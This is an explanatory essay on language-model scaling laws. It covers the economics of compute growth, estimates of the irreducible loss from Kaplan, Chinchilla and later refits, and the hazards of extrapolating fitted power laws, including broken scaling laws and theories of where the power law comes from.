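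How long training compute can keep growing depends on where the growth comes from. By Epoch AI's estimates, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. With a fixed budget, better chips would lower the loss by only about 2 percent a year.

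Spending on that scale has a foreseeable limit. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023 and growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year. These totals cover far more than pretraining, but AI companies have to pay for all of it.

Better algorithms could replace some of the growth in raw compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, combines an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year with a hardware gain of 1.4-fold. Together they would increase effective compute (the compute older methods would need for the same result) tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. With an exponent of 0.05, that would lower the loss by 6.9 percent a year, nearly as much as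 the growth in raw compute does now. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. But it bases this on the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, and training may not become cheaper at the same rate.

Ord had anticipated this reply. He argues that a threefold gain in efficiency lowers the constant in front of the formula but doesn't change the exponent, so the next improvement is as hard to get as before. On the plot, the line shifts down but keeps its slope. This matches what Hestness and colleagues found for better architectures in 2017, but it is not a general rule. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress it measured to the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to Transformers, and finds that this gain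 depended on scale. A gain that grows with scale changes the slope. But the 2020 curves describe Transformers, so they already include this gain, and a further change of slope would require another invention of that kind.

*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) examines how much efficiency can make up for a small exponent. In its example, a model starts at a loss of 1.0 nats with a year's worth of compute, the exponent is 0.048, and the electric power supply is fixed. Reaching 0.68 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50 percent on the correct token, takes about 3,000 times the compute, or about 3,000 years if hardware and software don't improve. If computation per unit of energy doubles every two years, the time falls to about 20 years. If it doubles every six months, Lu's formula gives about six years. The example leaves out the loss floor, and the target could lie below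 it, but the contrast between the three times does not depend on the exact target.

A later paper by Lu, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), describes diminishing returns as a rising burden of energy, time and hardware that repeated gains in efficiency have to offset. These gains do not follow from the power law, and estimates of their pace differ widely. Lu converts one estimate for image recognition into 0.75 efficiency doublings a year. The price of running a language model of a given ability fell 280-fold over two years, which Lu converts into about 4.1 doublings a year. Lu cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first concerns training a vision model and the second concerns the price of using a finished language model.

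### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Suppose that lowering the loss by one nat, at the rate that applies to the next small improvement, is worth v dollars, and that a unit of compute costs p dollars. Another unit of compute pays for itself if

v·αL/C > p.

The loss curve determines αL/C, the reduction in loss from one more unit of compute, and hardware prices determine p, the price of that unit. After a tenfold increase in compute, αL/C falls to about an eleventh of what it was. Unless compute has become cheaper, v, the value of a unit reduction in loss, must then be about eleven times as large for the next unit to be as good a purchase as before. The curve neither rules out such an increase in v nor makes it likely.

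Ord takes the possibility seriously, which is why his essay describes a paradox rather than a mistake. He explains the companies' enthusiasm by how much room they had to increase spending. A large company could afford a model requiring thousands of times the resources of any earlier experiment, and a model that could replace more than half of human labor might repay almost any price. Revenue from each model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran short. Financial returns might even grow more than proportionally with resources. Marginal returns would then be increasing in money while diminishing in loss, which would help explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

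Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the bolder version of this argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, which concedes steeply diminishing marginal returns. But he also wrote that the social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The conclusion follows if the premises are true. If value grew exponentially with the log of resources, it would grow as a fixed power of resources, and super-exponential growth eventually overtakes any such power. However, the argument depends on the claim about value, and Altman gives no measurements to support it.

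Revenue is one possible measure of returns. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, a reader, Ben West, pointed to two OpenAI graphs in which the company's compute and revenue both grew about threefold a year. Ord doubted that the compute was causing the revenue. With an exponent of 0.05, tripling compute lowers the loss by 5.3 percent. If compute were driving revenue, each reduction of that size would have to triple revenue, even as competitors, prices and the supply of new customers changed. Ord thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. It was also unclear which uses of compute the graph included. His skepticism seems right for these two graphs, since a few years of parallel growth cannot show which one drives the other.

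West also considered valuing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. At a constant human wage, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so doubling the task length would justify at most doubling the compute. West thought this too simple to be plausible, and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss is key to understanding advances in AI, but even a reliable link between loss and ability would not show how much the ability is worth.

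On the GPT-3 line, lowering the loss from 1.83 to 1.73 nats takes about 2,500 petaflop/s-days, and lowering it by another 0.1 takes about 8,900. At the $1,000 per petaflop/s-day that Jones estimated in 2020, the first improvement costs about $2.5 million and the second about $9 million. Whether the second is worth the money depends on what a model at 1.63 nats can do that a model at 1.73 cannot, and on what people would pay for the difference.

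## The irreducible loss

The enthusiasts' third premise was that the models of 2020 were still far from the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so the premise depends on estimates of it.

### The entropy of text

Suppose that after a certain context the next token is "red" half the time, "blue" a quarter of the time and "green" a quarter of the time. The best possible predictor assigns exactly these probabilities, and its average penalty is 1.04 nats. A model that instead assigns 0.25 to "red", 0.25 to "blue" and 0.5 to "green" has an average penalty of 1.21 nats. Of this, 1.04 nats are the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable it is. The other 0.17 nats are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

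The same split holds on average over all contexts and for any model. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, derive it as

loss = H(Y|X) + average KL divergence,

where X is the context, Y is the next token and H(Y|X) is the entropy of the next token given the context. H(Y|X) is the irreducible loss, or floor. The KL term is the reducible loss, and it is zero only for a model that has every probability right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the floor as the Bayes-optimal loss, meaning the loss of a predictor that makes the best possible use of the context.

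The floor is a property of the text, so a larger model or longer training cannot lower it, but it depends on how much context the model gets. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that extra context never increases the entropy. A minor character's surname that last appeared 3,000 tokens ago may be nearly unpredictable for a model that sees 1,024 tokens but easy to predict for one that sees 4,096.

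Researchers cannot measure the floor from a model's own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct, so that tokens given a probability of 70 percent are correct 70 percent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the average entropy of a fully calibrated model's predictions equals its loss. But a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token is also fully calibrated, and its loss is far above the floor. Its uncertainty combines the randomness of the text with everything the model has failed to learn. Researchers therefore usually estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and finding where it would level off.

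### Why the total loss bends

With a floor, the power law for compute becomes

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α,

where L∞ is the irreducible loss. The reducible loss, L − L∞, still follows a plain power law, so it is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. The total loss is not. The slope of log L against log C is

−α·(L − L∞)/L,

which is the exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. Far above the floor almost all of the loss is reducible, and the slope is close to −α. As the loss falls, the reducible share shrinks and the slope approaches zero. The curve therefore bends upward, away from any straight line drawn through its earlier part, and ends up flat.

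With a floor of 1.69 nats and an exponent of 0.155, the slope on a log-log plot is −0.068 at a loss of 3 nats, −0.043 at 2.34 and −0.018 at 1.91. Between the first two points it passes through −0.05, the slope of the 2020 line. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that fitting a power law is generally not the same as fitting a straight line on a log-log plot. In their experience, leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make the exponent too small by a factor of more than two.

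A floor also changes how much compute it takes to lower the loss. With an exponent of 0.155, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, while halving the total loss on the 2020 line, which has no floor, takes a million times as much. But if the floor is 1.69 nats, a total loss of 3 nats can never be halved. Marginal returns still diminish, and slightly faster than on the 2020 line. After a tenfold increase in compute, one more unit of compute lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much as it did before, compared with an eleventh on the 2020 line.

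### What OpenAI estimated in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues were sure that the irreducible loss was above zero, because the entropy of natural language is not zero. They did not know its value because, they wrote, "we see no sign that our models are approaching it". It seemed to be much lower than any loss they had reached, so they used formulas that treat zero as the minimum.

Later in the same paper they noted that their laws for compute and data start to conflict at a predicted loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that by this point a model would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the text's entropy, though they called the numbers highly uncertain. The conjecture fits poorly with the earlier remark. At ten petaflop/s-days their compute law gives a loss of 2.37 nats, and if the floor is 1.7, more than 70 percent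 of that loss is already irreducible.

In October 2020 a partly overlapping team at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which dealt much more with loss floors. The team trained Transformers on images, videos and mathematics problems and fitted a power law plus a constant in each case. For language they used the GPT-3 results and fitted a power law with no constant, explaining that even the largest language models did not yet allow "a meaningful estimate for the entropy of natural language".

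The image results in "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" show how close a model has to come to a floor before the floor becomes visible. A photograph reduced to 8 by 8 pixels is a sequence of 192 tokens, one for each color value of each pixel. The fitted floor was 3.12 nats per token, or about 600 nats per image, and the fitted law puts a model with a billion parameters only about 4 nats per image above it. A plot of the total loss is practically flat there, but the reducible loss still follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. No language model of 2020 gave comparable evidence of a floor. The fitted exponents for compute were 0.10 to 0.19 for images and only 0.048 for language. Leaving a needed floor out of the language fit would lower its exponent, but different kinds of data may also have different exponents.

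A fitted constant may not equal the entropy. Henighan and colleagues had to assume that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would predict perfectly. If Transformers have a weakness that increasing their size does not fix, the curve will level off above the entropy. It will also level off early if only one resource grows, which is why Barkeshli and colleagues fit a separate constant for every dataset size when they vary the number of parameters. Even when the curves visibly level off, estimates of the constant can disagree. For the mathematics problems, the fit against model size gave 0.28 nats and the fit against compute gave 0.14.

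### The Chinchilla formula and its refits

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, fitted a floor for language. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, mainly to find the best split of compute between model size and data. They then described the final losses with the formula

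L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which the paper identifies with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss of a perfectly trained Transformer with N parameters. The third is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a sample of D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 nats, so on this fit 87 percent of its loss is irreducible.

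Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature without assuming a formula for the loss. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of these points. The lines led to different predictions for larger models. A floor on the loss would produce such a bend, but so could other things.

Two years later a team at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a published scatter plot in which the color of each point encodes its loss. This gave losses accurate to about 0.01 nats. With 240 points they obtained

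L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The standard error of the floor is 0.03, so it differs from the original value by about four standard errors. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the difference arose mainly because they had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made their optimizer stop before it found the best values. Rounding the published exponents made the fit even worse.

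The correction of 0.12 nats is small relative to the total loss but large relative to the reducible part. The Chinchilla model is 0.23 nats above the estimated irreducible loss with the original values, before rounding, and 0.16 nats above it with the refitted values. Changing the fitting procedure, while keeping the same formula and largely the same runs, thus reduces the estimated room for improvement by almost a third.

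*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to the Chinchilla team's runs on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, with the two exponents set equal. The fit implies an irreducible loss of 1.87 nats.

The most recent estimate comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured loss per byte of text to compare models with different tokenizers. They used English web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. From 28 groups of models they estimated a shared floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The largest models in Delphi, a family of openly released models, have 9.7 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the same pages. Between 25 and 42 percent of that loss is therefore reducible, depending on where in the range the floor lies.

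| Estimate | Text | Floor, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (conjecture) | Web pages linked from Reddit | about 1.7 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind's mix of web pages, books, news and code | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The same mix | 1.82 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | 1.87 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | English web pages of August 2026 | about 1.36 (1.12 to 1.43) |

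The last row uses a conversion of 4.3 characters per token, the ratio Kaplan and colleagues counted for their own text. The tokenizers and texts differ between rows, so not all of the spread in the table is error.

Still, much of the remaining loss could be irreducible. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. Beyond the range of the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another. Some of this came from imprecise fitting, since the standard procedure left the fitting error 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible value. But on simulated data, two fits whose errors were within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor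 of 75. A high floor with a steep exponent can produce nearly the same curve over the measured range as a low floor with a shallow one.

The formula may also be wrong. Barkeshli and colleagues found that a small neural network predicted their measured losses clearly better than the Chinchilla formula did, and they argue that the formula has no strong theoretical basis. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run widens. E is its prediction for infinite model size and infinite data, where that gap is infinite. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists the choice of irreducible loss among the main uncertainties in its extrapolations.

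### Two curves that agree where the data are

The compute law of January 2020 and the Chinchilla formula imply opposite things about the long run, and a direct comparison shows how little they differ over the range where researchers had measurements. Let c be the base-10 logarithm of training compute in operations. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues is then

L = 26.387 / 10^(0.05c).

For the Chinchilla formula, let model size grow as C^0.46 and data as C^0.54, which is the split that the fitted formula recommends. The exponents for compute are then 0.34 × 0.46 = 0.156 and 0.28 × 0.54 = 0.151, and the formula becomes approximately

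L = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156c) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512c).

| Compute, operations | No floor | Floor of 1.69 | Second curve relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | +1% |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 | −1% |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.34 | −1% |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 | +2% |
| 10^23 | 1.87 | 2.01 | +8% |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 | +15% |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 | +36% |
| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.74 | +66% |
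| No limit | 0 | 1.69 | |

The two curves stay within 3 percent of each other from 10^19 to 10^22 operations, but they are 15 percent apart at 10^24. As compute increases without limit, one curve approaches a loss of zero and the other approaches 1.69.

The two curves have almost the same height in the first four rows partly by luck, because the studies used different text and tokenizers and counted compute differently. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 nats on DeepMind's text for a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, while the GPT-3 line gives 1.73 on OpenAI's. The curves' shapes matter more than their heights. Between 10^19 and 10^22 operations, the curve with the floor has an average slope of −0.049, and a well-placed straight line stays within about 1.5 percent of it, or 0.04 nats. That is only about twice the variation between runs with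 different random starting values. Careful measurements would show the bend, but it would be easy to miss or to attribute to something else.

A measured slope doesn't determine the floor, because it depends on both the floor and the exponent, and only the curvature can separate the two. The GPT-3 line, for example, has a slope of −0.048 at 1.73 nats. That fits a floor of zero with an exponent of 0.048, but also a floor of 0.90 with an exponent of 0.10, or a floor of 1.19 with an exponent of 0.155.

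The small models in the 2020 data favor a curve with no floor, but they don't settle the matter. Below 10^19 operations the curves separate again, by 7 percent at 10^18 and 17 percent at 10^17, and the runs of Kaplan and colleagues in that region lie on the straight line. But the smallest Chinchilla model had 70 million parameters, so nobody had fitted the formula to such small runs. Leaving out the embeddings also distorts the results most in this region, according to Pearce and Song, who recommend that future studies count all parameters and include a constant in the relation between loss and compute.

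The other is GPT-3 itself, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations and was at most slightly above the line. If the floor on GPT-3's text had been 1.69, a loss of 1.73 would have been almost all irreducible, and the curve would have nearly flattened before reaching it. The floor for that text and tokenizer was therefore probably well below 1.69, but the data could not show how far below, so they did not settle the third premise.

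If the floor on GPT-3's text was 1.36 nats per token, as the 2026 estimate suggests, the straight line would reach it at about 140 times GPT-3's compute, and the actual curve would have to bend before that. Across the estimated range of 1.12 to 1.43 nats, the line would reach the floor somewhere between about 50 and 9,000 times GPT-3's compute. Branwen's target for human-level prediction, 0.86 nats, is below the whole range, so no model of any size could reach it on this text. These figures are uncertain because Branwen derived the target from a different text, and web pages from 2026 may be more or less predictable than GPT-3's mix. But they show that a floor well below the current loss can still interrupt the line within a few orders of magnitude of compute.

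### Adding random tokens

A bend in the loss curve need not mean that the models have stopped learning, as a thought experiment proposed by Kaplan and colleagues shows. Suppose we append a string of random tokens to every passage in the training text. No model can predict these tokens, so they raise the loss by an amount that training cannot remove.

Suppose a dataset has 100 random tokens for every 900 ordinary ones. Each random token is equally likely to be any of the 50,257 in the vocabulary, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 10.8 nats on it. The average loss is then 0.9 times the loss on ordinary text plus 1.08 nats. On the GPT-3 line, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss on ordinary text from 2.16 to 1.73 nats, or 20 percent. With the random tokens included, the loss falls from 3.03 to 2.64 nats, or 13 percent. The average slope changes from −0.048 to −0.030, and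 if the GPT-3 line continues, the loss on the mixed data flattens out at 1.08 nats or above.

Both curves describe models that make exactly the same predictions on ordinary text, though someone who saw only the second curve might conclude that scaling was running out. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the distance from the noise floor would be the more meaningful measure in such a case, and that even a small decrease in that distance might go with a large improvement in quality.

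The thought experiment also weakens any argument based on percentages of the total loss, including Ord's point about how hard it is to halve the loss. Adding noise makes halving the loss harder or impossible, even though the models can do exactly what they could before. The noise doesn't affect the fall in loss on the ordinary tokens, measured in nats.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbor, so the floor is known exactly. At a point with 13 neighbors, even a predictor that knows the whole network has a loss of ln 13, or 2.56 nats. A model that reached the floor would have learned everything about the network, yet its loss would be far higher than GPT-3's on text. The height of a floor therefore doesn't indicate how much a model can learn before reaching it.

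The height of the floor also depends on the units. A floor of 0.317 nats per byte equals 1.27 nats per token if tokens average four bytes, and 1.59 if they average five. In the image experiments of Henighan and colleagues, the same photographs had a floor of about 3.1 nats per token at 8 by 8 pixels, 2.6 at 16 by 16 and 2.2 at 32 by 32. The larger images contain more detail in total, but each color value is easier to predict from its neighbors.

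A minimum loss therefore does not by itself imply a limit on ability. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognize objects and found that larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly stopped falling.

The analogy with random tokens is limited, however, because in the thought experiment everyone knows which tokens are random and can leave them out of the average, while in ordinary text the unpredictable part is spread over nearly every token. Estimates of its size differ by tenths of a nat, which is as much as the entire reducible loss of a model like Chinchilla. The thought experiment also doesn't show that the remaining reducible loss contains anything valuable, since it could consist largely of trivia about how websites format their pages. The floor also limits what a model can learn from next-token prediction. A model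 that reached it would have no errors left to correct on that kind of text with that length of context, and further improvement would require other data, longer contexts or another kind of training.

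## Whether a good fit justifies extrapolation

The enthusiasts' second premise was that the loss would keep following the power law for several more orders of magnitude of compute. In 2020 nobody had trained models that large, so the main support for the premise was how well the power law fitted existing runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted much the same range nearly as well but diverged from the power law beyond it, so a good fit alone doesn't justify extrapolation. A good fit is still some evidence, and its strength depends mainly on how wide the fitted range is and whether anyone can explain why the loss should follow a power law.

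### What a straight line rules out

Fitting a formula means choosing the constants that bring its curve closest to the measured points. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a straight line will fit that stretch well whatever the true formula is. Logarithmic axes make a bend even harder to see. In the January 2020 experiments, the fitted loss falls by a factor of only 2.5 over eight orders of magnitude of compute, which leaves little room for a bend to show.

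A formula in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed number of nats, rather than a fixed percentage, can stay within about 0.02 nats of the 2020 compute law between 0.01 and 10 petaflop/s-days. That gap is no larger than the variation between runs. At a million petaflop/s-days, however, the formula gives a loss of 0.7 nats where the power law gives 1.3, and soon after 10^8 it reaches zero, which is impossible. Over the full eight orders of magnitude, even the best version of the formula misses the power law by up to 0.2 nats, which careful measurements can easily detect.

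A good fit over a wide range rules out many formulas that would fit a narrow one. Suppose the true curve bends steadily on logarithmic axes but stays within 1 percent of a straight line over eight orders of magnitude. Its distance from the line grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle of the range. Two orders of magnitude beyond the data, the line is wrong by 3.5 percent, and four orders beyond, by 7 percent. If the data had covered only three orders of magnitude with the same 1 percent fit, a projection of three more would be wrong by 17 percent.

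This calculation assumes that the curve keeps bending as it did before. If it changes abruptly instead, the width of the range offers much less protection. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in their caveats that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and called those for model size and compute "especially mysterious". Without a theory of these laws, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

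"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares its laws to the ideal gas law and expresses hope for a theory that would explain them as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. The comparison also illustrates the danger of extrapolating from a good fit, because the ideal gas law works very well at ordinary pressures but fails when a gas is about to condense, and rough measurements at ordinary pressures do not show where that happens.

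### Small errors in a small exponent

Even if the loss keeps following a power law, the fitted exponent will be slightly wrong. An error of δ in the exponent, extrapolated over k orders of magnitude, changes the predicted loss by a factor of 10^(δk). An error of 0.005 over four orders of magnitude changes it by a factor of 10^0.02, or about 5 percent. If the exponent is 0.05, training with 2.5 times less compute raises the loss by about the same amount.

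| Orders of magnitude beyond the data | Exponent off by 0.005: error in loss | As a factor in compute | Steady bend of 1 percent within the data: error in loss | As a factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3 | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.6 | 3.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 2.5 | 7.0% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 7.2% | 4.0 | 11.5% | 8.8 |

An error of 0.005 in the exponent is realistic. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050 to the corrected compute data and derived 0.054 from their equation for learning curves. They called this excellent agreement, and for most purposes it is, but over four orders of magnitude the difference amounts to a factor of two in compute. Without the correction for batch size, the exponent was 0.057, and the GPT-3 paper gave 0.048.

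Random variation cannot explain this spread. Twenty runs spaced evenly over eight orders of magnitude, each off by about 0.02 nats, would determine the exponent to within roughly 0.0003. The differences come from the methods used, so an error bar calculated from the scatter of the points around the curve would be far too narrow. Many studies give no error bar. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods produce a single best estimate of the curve.

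None of this casts doubt on the premise that the loss will keep falling, but it matters to someone who wants to predict how much it will cost to reach a given loss or when a company will get there.

### How fitting choices change the result

Researchers make many choices before they have a curve to extrapolate. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a formula to the trend. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, and only 19 provide analysis code. Most do not report any meaningful check of the law. The survey includes the January 2020 paper in this group, though GPT-3 provided a check four months later. Only 13 of the papers involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude ahead a scaling law remains accurate.

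They also refitted three collections of training runs, changing one choice at a time. Some of the results are unsettling:

- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22.
- Dropping the larger models from their own runs, and keeping those up to about 100 million parameters, greatly changed the recommended balance between data and model size.
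- Using one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for all models, instead of finding the best one for each, changed the fit dramatically.
- On the Chinchilla runs, a search that started from the published constants ended almost where it began, although a broader search found a better fit.
- The joint equation from January 2020 consistently gave the absurd result that the best amount of training data is a single data point. Li and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the 2020 paper reports so little about its procedure.

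Most of these comparisons concern how to divide compute between model size and data, and the recommended divisions vary much more than the resulting losses do. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. On their fitted line, 20 percent more compute lowers the loss by less than 1 percent. The survey therefore gives strong reason to distrust a recommended model size far outside the data, but weaker reason to distrust the predicted loss.

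The weaker reason still has some force. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the constants in nearly all their fits, including those to Chinchilla's runs, changed with the window of data used. Their confidence intervals omit this source of error. Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative fits, which did concern the compute needed for a given loss, also diverged widely beyond the range of the data.

### Broken scaling laws

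A power law can also give way to another power law with a different exponent. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves of this kind. With a single change of slope, which they call a break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f).

Here y is the error, x is the quantity that grows (compute, data or parameters) and a is the error floor. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, and the error above the floor falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further break adds another bracket.

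This formula can match any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a close fit is no evidence for it. They tested it on larger runs left out of the fit. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69 percent of a set of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of 20 language tasks, while a plain power law did best on 3 percent of the image tasks and 10 percent of the language tasks.

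The language tasks include five measurements of how a language model's loss changes as its training data grows, which is the relationship at issue here. On these, the plain power law had typical errors of 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a floor cut them to between 0.03 and 0.17 percent, and the formula with breaks did about as well, at 0.04 to 0.10 percent. For language-model loss, then, the floor removed most of the plain power law's error, and breaks added little. For the loss of translation models, the plain power law was off by 19 to 30 percent.

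Caballero and colleagues also tested how early a break can be predicted. They trained small Transformers to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and more than a thousand runs at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. When they replaced the real results with noiseless points calculated from the formula itself, they still needed points up to about 415. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

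A gradual break in a loss curve would be almost as hard to predict. Suppose the exponent drops from 0.05 to 0.025 at some level of compute, with f = 1 and no floor. At a tenth of that compute, the loss is only 0.2 percent above the original power law, and at the break itself it is 1.7 percent above. The gap grows to 6 percent at ten times the compute of the break and 12 percent at a hundred times. Since runs vary by about 1 percent, a company would see the bend only around the time it had paid for a model at the break.

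Improvement can speed up after a break, as it did in the addition task, where the curve became steeper. If no new break occurs, extrapolation can be accurate far beyond the fitted range. In one test on language tasks, the formula was accurate at scales more than 100,000 times larger than any in the fit.

### Reasons to expect the line to continue

The best argument for extrapolating in 2020 was that the trend held across a wide range of model sizes. The smallest models had 768 parameters and could learn little beyond which tokens are common, while the largest wrote coherent paragraphs. The slope of the loss curve barely changed across that range, even though the models were learning very different things. It would be odd if such a consistent trend happened to end at the limit of OpenAI's computing budget.

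The data range, however, was much narrower, a little over two orders of magnitude. Using 10,000 times as much compute requires about 12 times as much text under the 2020 recommendations and about 100 times as much under Chinchilla's split. Extrapolating far in compute therefore depends on a relation between loss and data that researchers had tested much less.

The exponents were also similar on different kinds of text, so the slope was not due to the choice of test text. However, Kaplan and colleagues trained all the models they tested on WebText2, so these results are not independent replications. GPT-3 is better evidence, because OpenAI trained it on a different mixture of text and the exponent was still 0.048.

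The regularities also appear in much simpler systems. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models with a context of 100 tokens. When they counted parameters as OpenAI's 2020 paper did, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.74, compared with C^0.73 in that paper. This makes it less likely that the 2020 results depended on details of OpenAI's set-up.

Zhao recommends judging a scaling law by whether it predicts larger runs left out of the fit, and by whether the remaining errors look random. Scaling laws passed a test of this kind with GPT-3 and later with GPT-4. But Zhao warns that a fitted line can stay accurate for several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears. Researchers might be able to predict that bottleneck if they had a theory of where the power law comes from.

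### Theories of the power law

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed a reason why loss falls as a power law in model size. Real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. Photographs of a face, for example, each have millions of pixels but differ mainly in lighting, angle and expression. The number of independent ways the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d.

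A network with N parameters in effect divides d-dimensional data into about N regions and fits a simple function in each. The width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the function is linear, its error shrinks with the square of the width. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this relation on artificial problems in which they could vary d, and also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type models. Under this relation, the 2020 exponent of 0.076 would put the dimension of text at about 53.

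On this account, the power law ends when the regions are as small as the finest detail worth learning, or when there is too little data to fill them. If text had more dimensions at finer scales, the exponent would drop at those scales, producing a break in the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens do not obviously lie on a manifold (a smooth surface).

Another family of theories, which includes work by Eric Michaud and colleagues, assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, and that the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common skills still incurs loss on the rarer ones, and the sum of those losses falls as n^−α. If n is proportional to the number of parameters, this sum follows a power law in model size. The assumption about frequencies is plausible, since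 word frequencies in text also follow a power law. In Zhao's more general version, the exponent depends on how quickly the training method learns new components as well as on the data.

The power law would then end when the list of skills ran out, or when the remaining skills were too rare in the training text for a model to learn. With a finite list, the curve would follow a power law plus a constant until the model had learned the last skill, and then go flat. The earlier points would not show that the curve was about to flatten, and a floor estimated from them would be too low.

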